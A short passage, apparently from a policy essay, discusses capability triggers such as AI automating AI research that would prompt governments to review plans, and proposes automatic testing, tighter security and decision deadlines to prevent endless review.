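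Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that make governments reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Requiring only a review avoids stopping a model because of a misleading test, but officials can keep reviewing until it is too late to act. A government could reduce both problems by automatically starting cheap responses, such as independent testing and tighter security, and setting a deadline for deciding on expensive ones. If officials then chose to do nothing more, they would have to publish the probability of catastrophe and the costs they based that choice on.
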